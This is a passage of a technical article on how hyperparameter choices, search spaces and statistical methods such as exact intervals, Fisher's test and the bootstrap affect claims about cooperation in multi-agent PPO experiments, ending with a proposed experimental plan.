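In the version Pant and Yu examined, η is 0.50 and β is 0.30. If α is at most 1, taking more always raises an agent's payoff by at least 0.35g per unit, or by at least 0.20g if the agent counts its partner's loss as its own. Unless a later loss of trust outweighs this, the agents missed an easy gain. Independent soft actor-critic (ISAC), an algorithm that explores differently, did learn to take more as η rose.

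Pant and Yu tested whether a low entropy weight caused the collapse by trying weights of 0.005, 0.01 (the default), 0.05 and 0.20. At each value, most runs still ended at zero. They conclude that the collapse is a structural behaviour of IPPO under these rewards.

The test supports only the narrower conclusion that raising the entropy weight alone, to as much as 20 times the default, does not prevent the collapse in most runs. The effect could still be large, because "most" could mean 29 runs in 30 or 16 in 30. The learning rate, λ, the number of epochs and the schedules could also matter, separately or together with the entropy weight. The form of the policy could matter too. For actions on a continuous scale, PPO programs usually draw from a normal distribution, whose entropy depends only on its spread. The entropy bonus then makes an agent try a wider range of actions but does not move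 its average action away from zero.

Another experiment by Pant and Yu shows how a sweep can miss the setting that matters. MADDPG and two related algorithms kept crashing in a six-agent game. Pant and Yu trained them with three critic learning rates, three reward schemes and five seeds, and all 135 runs crashed at the same step. Yet in longer runs, the same algorithms mostly trained successfully when each agent received only its own reward. Pant and Yu attribute the difference to a setting outside the sweep, the amount of experience the program collects before its first update.

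### Varying one setting or several at once

A one-at-a-time sweep starts from a default configuration and changes a single setting in each experiment. Li and colleagues used this design in their robustness study, and a single change altered the team score by as much as 190%. In 9 of 18 tasks, changing one setting improved performance more than switching to another algorithm. (The comparison somewhat favours the settings, because there were 33 changed configurations to choose from and only three algorithms.)

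Such sweeps cannot detect interactions. The Hanabi experiments on λ contain a clear case. These are two-player scores with partners from other runs:

| | Entropy weight 0.01 | Entropy weight 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.9 | 22.78 | 24.13 |
| λ = 1 | 23.14 | 10.07 |

An experimenter who starts from the top left and changes each setting alone sees two small improvements and concludes that neither change does any harm. But changing both together cuts the score by more than half.

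A full grid of settings would show whether a cooperation result depends on them, but it often takes too much compute. Random sampling instead draws all the settings at once for each trial, from stated ranges. Forty trials test 40 different learning rates and 40 different entropy weights, while a grid with three values per setting never tests more than three of each. This helps when nobody knows in advance which settings matter. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of single-agent methods, found that the learning rate mattered most overall for a robot-control method called ACT, but on several tasks the action horizon, which researchers tune less often, mattered more.

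Random sampling also gives an estimate of the share of reasonable settings under which a claim holds. If method A beats PPO in 30 of 30 sampled configurations, the 95% interval for that share is 88% to 100%. If it wins in 40 of 50, the interval is about 66% to 90%.

The share of sampled settings under which a claim holds depends on how the experimenter samples them. Suppose a claim holds only for entropy weights below 0.01, and the experimenter samples weights between 0.001 and 0.1. Sampling evenly on a logarithmic scale puts half the draws below 0.01, but a linear scale puts only 9% there. A paper therefore has to state the ranges and the sampling rule along with the share.

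Experimenters also need to separate variation between settings from variation between seeds. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) trains each algorithm with five settings and five seeds per setting. It calculates the seed variance within each setting, and the hyperparameter variance from the five settings' average scores. The hyperparameter variance still includes some variation from seeds. If single runs have a variance of 100, averages of five runs have a variance of 20 even when the setting has no effect, so experimenters should subtract that amount before attributing the rest to the settings.

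### How the search space can decide the winner

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, show that two careful searches can support conflicting conclusions. They trained an image classifier with Adam and with two simpler optimisers, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and SGD with momentum. When they tuned only the learning rate, the simpler optimisers did better, but when they also tuned the small constant in Adam's denominator (κ above), all three performed about equally well.

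Adam's step is proportional to m/(√v + κ). When κ is very large, √v no longer matters, and Adam turns into gradient descent with momentum. The wider search space therefore allowed Adam to act as the optimizer it was being compared with. The same can happen in cooperation studies. If method A is PPO with an added reward, and the search range for that reward's weight includes zero, then A includes PPO as a special case. Apart from luck in the search, a tuned A cannot do worse than a tuned PPO.

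More seeds do not solve this problem. A significance test measures how much results could change with new seeds, not how much they could change with another search space. Cooper and colleagues call a procedure deceptive if, within a given computing budget, someone could use it to reach both a conclusion and its opposite. Their remedy is a stricter form of random search:

1. Run K × R random trials.
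2. Split them into R groups of K trials.
3. Draw the usual conclusion from each group separately.
4. Accept a conclusion only if all R groups agree.

They prove that this prevents contradictory conclusions if R is large enough:

```
R ≥ √( t · e^(dK) / K )
```

Here t is the number of trials that someone trying to produce a misleading result can run, and two permitted sampling rules may differ by at most a factor of e^d in the probability they give any setting. With K = 10 and t = 10,000, 53 groups (530 trials) are enough if permitted rules differ by at most about 10% (d = 0.1). If they can differ by a factor of 2.7 (d = 1), the experiment needs almost 47,000 trials.

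The guarantee therefore applies only if researchers roughly agree on the search space. It would not cover the original Adam dispute, because a search that fixes κ assigns zero probability to the values that the other search explores. Where it does apply, the guarantee ensures that conclusions are consistent, but they may still be wrong.

For their own experiment, Cooper and colleagues relaxed the rule. They ran 200 trials per optimiser, took 10,000 random subsamples and recorded the majority conclusion in each. In about 79% of the subsamples, this conclusion went against the claim that SGD beats Adam. A researcher would therefore reject the claim with a 75% agreement threshold but conclude nothing with an 80% threshold. Cooper and colleagues advise researchers to choose a threshold for their own task, explain how they chose the search ranges, and widen the ranges until performance starts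 to fall.

### Measuring how much an algorithm relies on tuning

*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, by Adkins, Bowling and White, measures how much an algorithm gains when an experimenter tunes it separately for each environment. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each setting and environment, average the return over training and over many seeds.
2. Rescale the averages so that the 5th percentile of all results in an environment becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. If these percentiles are 100 and 900, a return of 740 becomes 0.8.
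3. Take the best score in each environment and average these. This is the score with separate tuning.
4. Find the single setting with the best average across environments, and subtract its score from the result of step 3.

Suppose an algorithm has these rescaled scores:

| Setting | Game 1 | Game 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

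With separate tuning, the experimenter uses X in game 1 and Z in game 2, for an average score of 0.95. The best single setting is Y, which averages 0.75. The sensitivity is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20. An algorithm that scores 0.3 with every setting has a sensitivity of zero, so sensitivity is informative only alongside the score.

Adkins and colleagues measured sensitivity to settings in PPO and six variants that normalise advantages, observations or value targets. They tested 625 combinations of λ, the entropy weight and the two learning rates on five simulated robots, with 200 runs each. No variant raised the tuned score while lowering sensitivity. All three kinds of advantage normalisation raised the score and the sensitivity. The usual kind, which rescales each minibatch, raised the score more than the sensitivity, while the other two raised the sensitivity more. This counts against the idea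 that normalising advantages makes PPO easier to tune, at least for single robots.

They also counted how many settings need separate tuning to reach 95% of the best score. Some variants gained little from tuning more than three settings, while others kept improving with each additional one. Two algorithms can therefore have the same sensitivity but require very different amounts of tuning.

The measure depends on the chosen environments and the grid. Adding tasks on which every setting does well could make an algorithm look robust. The study also left out combinations that crashed in more than 10% of runs, which hides one kind of sensitivity. Finally, the measure requires a score for which higher is better. This makes the cooperation fraction unsuitable in a social dilemma, for the same reason that it is a poor tuning target.

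### Statistics for all-or-nothing outcomes

Averages can mislead when each run ends in either full cooperation or full defection, as often happens in the public goods game. For PPO-ACT at r = 4, Yang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 66% to 90% for the cooperation fraction, with a midpoint of 78%. About 39 of the 50 runs reached full cooperation and about 11 ended in defection, so no population cooperated at the 78% level. At r = 3, cooperation collapsed in the run they show in detail, but the interval implies that about 31 of 50 runs cooperated.

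The natural summary of such data is the number of cooperative runs. The usual interval, the average plus or minus about two standard errors, fails when all runs agree, because the standard deviation is then zero and the program prints "nan" ("not a number"). In *TUC-PPO*, Yang and colleagues explain that a zero standard deviation makes the interval impossible to calculate. Similar entries appear in *LMFPPO-UBP*, which Yang and colleagues posted in 2026.

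An exact interval exists, however. If each run has a probability q of ending in cooperation, the probability of no cooperative runs in 50 is (1 − q)^50. The upper limit of the 95% interval is the value of q at which this falls to 2.5%:

```
(1 − q)^50 = 0.025
q          = 1 − 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.071
```

After 0 cooperative runs in 50, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. With fewer runs, much less is certain:

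| Runs, none cooperative | Upper limit of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 50 | 7% |
| 100 | 4% |

If none of five runs cooperates, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval for the share of cooperative runs is 0% to 52%. A paper that reports "PPO never cooperates" after five such runs has not ruled out cooperation in half of all runs. The exact method also avoids limits above 100%, which the usual normal approximation can produce. For 49 cooperative runs in 50, the approximation gives 94% to 102%, and the exact method gives 89% to 99.9%.

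Experimenters can compare two methods with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would split the cooperative runs at least as unevenly. If seven of ten runs are cooperative under one method and three of ten under the other, the p-value is 0.18, so the difference could easily be luck. With the same proportions in 50 runs per method (35 against 15), the p-value is below 0.001.

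Adding agents does not increase the sample size. A grid of 40,000 agents that share a network and learn from each other's behaviour counts as one run, even if the trained population is tested more than once.

When outcomes are less clear-cut, a histogram can help show whether they form two groups. Hartigan's dip test measures how strongly the data depart from a single peak. Pant and Yu applied it to three algorithms, with 16 runs each, whose returns seemed to fall into a low and a high cluster. The test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak for two algorithms (p = 0.004 and 0.005) but not for the third (p = 0.35). They therefore describe the third algorithm's returns as having one peak, which the test does not establish, because 16 runs may be too few to detect two. They also pooled runs with different reward schemes, which could itself produce two clusters.

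### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

Researchers raised concerns about random seeds before most multi-agent PPO studies were published. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues took ten runs of one algorithm that differed only in their seeds and split them into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms.

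In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five algorithms on 26 Atari games with 100 runs each, then drew smaller samples of those runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. Most papers on this benchmark used three or five runs and compared median scores across games, but Agarwal and colleagues found that the median needed 50 to 100 runs to be reliable. They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of all results and averages the rest. One extreme result cannot distort it, and it varies less between samples than the median.

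The interquartile mean suits team scores in shared-reward tasks, but it misrepresents all-or-nothing cooperation:

| Cooperative runs out of 20 | Mean | Interquartile mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 12 | 60% | 70% | 100% |
| 15 | 75% | 100% | 100% |

Bootstrap intervals show the uncertainty of almost any summary statistic. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the observed runs, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the statistic. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If there are several tasks, it resamples the runs within each task separately. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends using the bootstrap by default and checking the distribution of the data before using a method that assumes more about it.

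The bootstrap only resamples observed outcomes. If all 50 runs ended in defection, every new sample also contains 50 defections, and the interval for the cooperation rate is 0% to 0%. The bootstrap is also unreliable for very small samples. Agarwal and colleagues found that intervals based on three runs were too narrow.

### Cross-play scores that share a run

Eight training runs give 28 pairings, but these are not 28 independent results, because every run takes part in seven of them. Suppose that a pair's score is the sum of one contribution from each run, and that these contributions have variance σ². The variance of the average score is then:

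```
treating 28 pairings as independent:   2σ² / 28 ≈ 0.07σ²
actual value for all 28 pairings:      4σ² / 8  = 0.5σ²
four pairings that share no run:       2σ² / 4  = 0.5σ²
```

Treating the pairings as independent makes the standard error about 2.6 times too small, so an experimenter could easily mistake luck for a real difference. When Wolski and colleagues compared implementations, they avoided this by using each run in only one pairing per implementation to estimate standard errors. In the example, this loses no precision.

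The other pairings add information when scores depend on whether two runs adopted the same convention. Experimenters can then average over all pairings and bootstrap by resampling whole runs, leaving out any pairing of a run with its own copy. Wolski and colleagues also observed that cross-play scores tend to form several clusters. A handful of runs may miss one of these clusters.

### A plan for testing "method A cooperates more than PPO"

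Suppose method A is a new kind of critic for the public goods game, and its inventors say that it produces cooperation at r = 4.5, where defecting pays 0.5 more per round. Method A leaves the payoffs unchanged. (If it added a reward, the experimenter would first have to calculate how far that reward moves the threshold.)

The experimenter fixes the settings and ranges in advance:

| Setting | Range | Sampling |
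|---|---|---|
| Entropy weight | 0.001 to 0.1 | Even on a logarithmic scale |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 to 0.01 | Even on a logarithmic scale |
| 1 − γ | 0.01 to 0.1 | Even on a logarithmic scale |
| λ | 0.8 to 1 | Even |
| Clipping threshold | 0.05 to 0.3 | Even |
| Epochs | 1, 4 or 10 | Equal chances |
| Learning-rate schedule | Constant or linear to zero | Equal chances |

Each batch contains 16 rounds in four minibatches, so that λ and the clipping threshold can have an effect. The experiment then has four steps:

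1. **Check competence at r = 6,** where cooperating pays for every agent. Draw combinations until 60 of them lead at least one method to 90% cooperation. Keep a combination if only one method fails, since that failure is evidence about the method, and report how often each one failed.
2. **Train both methods at r = 4.5** with each of the 60 combinations and the same five seeds, for a total of 600 runs.
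3. **Test the trained agents** with sampled actions and with greedy ones. Count a run as cooperative if more than half of the greedy actions are cooperative, so that randomness from the entropy bonus does not count as cooperation.
4. **Compare the methods within each combination.** Method A leads if it has more cooperative runs out of five, and ties do not count as leads.

*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends using separate environments for developing methods and for comparing them. Choosing the combinations at r = 6 and comparing the methods at r = 4.5 follows this recommendation.

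Leads can also come from luck. If both methods cooperated in half of their runs, A would still lead in about 38% of combinations. The exact 95% interval for the share of leads determines the verdict:

| Combinations in which A leads, out of 60 | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 39 or more | A cooperates more under most reasonable settings |
| 22 to 38 | Undecided; the claim has to name the settings |
| 21 or fewer | A does not cooperate more under most reasonable settings |

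The experimenter should publish the ties and losses too, because 20 leads and 40 ties support a different conclusion from 20 leads and 40 losses. Plotting A's lead against each setting can show where it disappears. A small grid over the two most influential settings can then test whether they interact.

The inventors might make the stronger claim that PPO can never produce cooperation at r = 4.5. To test this, the experimenter trains PPO with 50 new seeds, using the combination of settings that produced cooperation most often. If 40 of those runs end in cooperation under greedy evaluation, the claim is false, however many combinations A won. If none do, PPO's rate of cooperation with that combination is probably below 7%, and other combinations remain untested.
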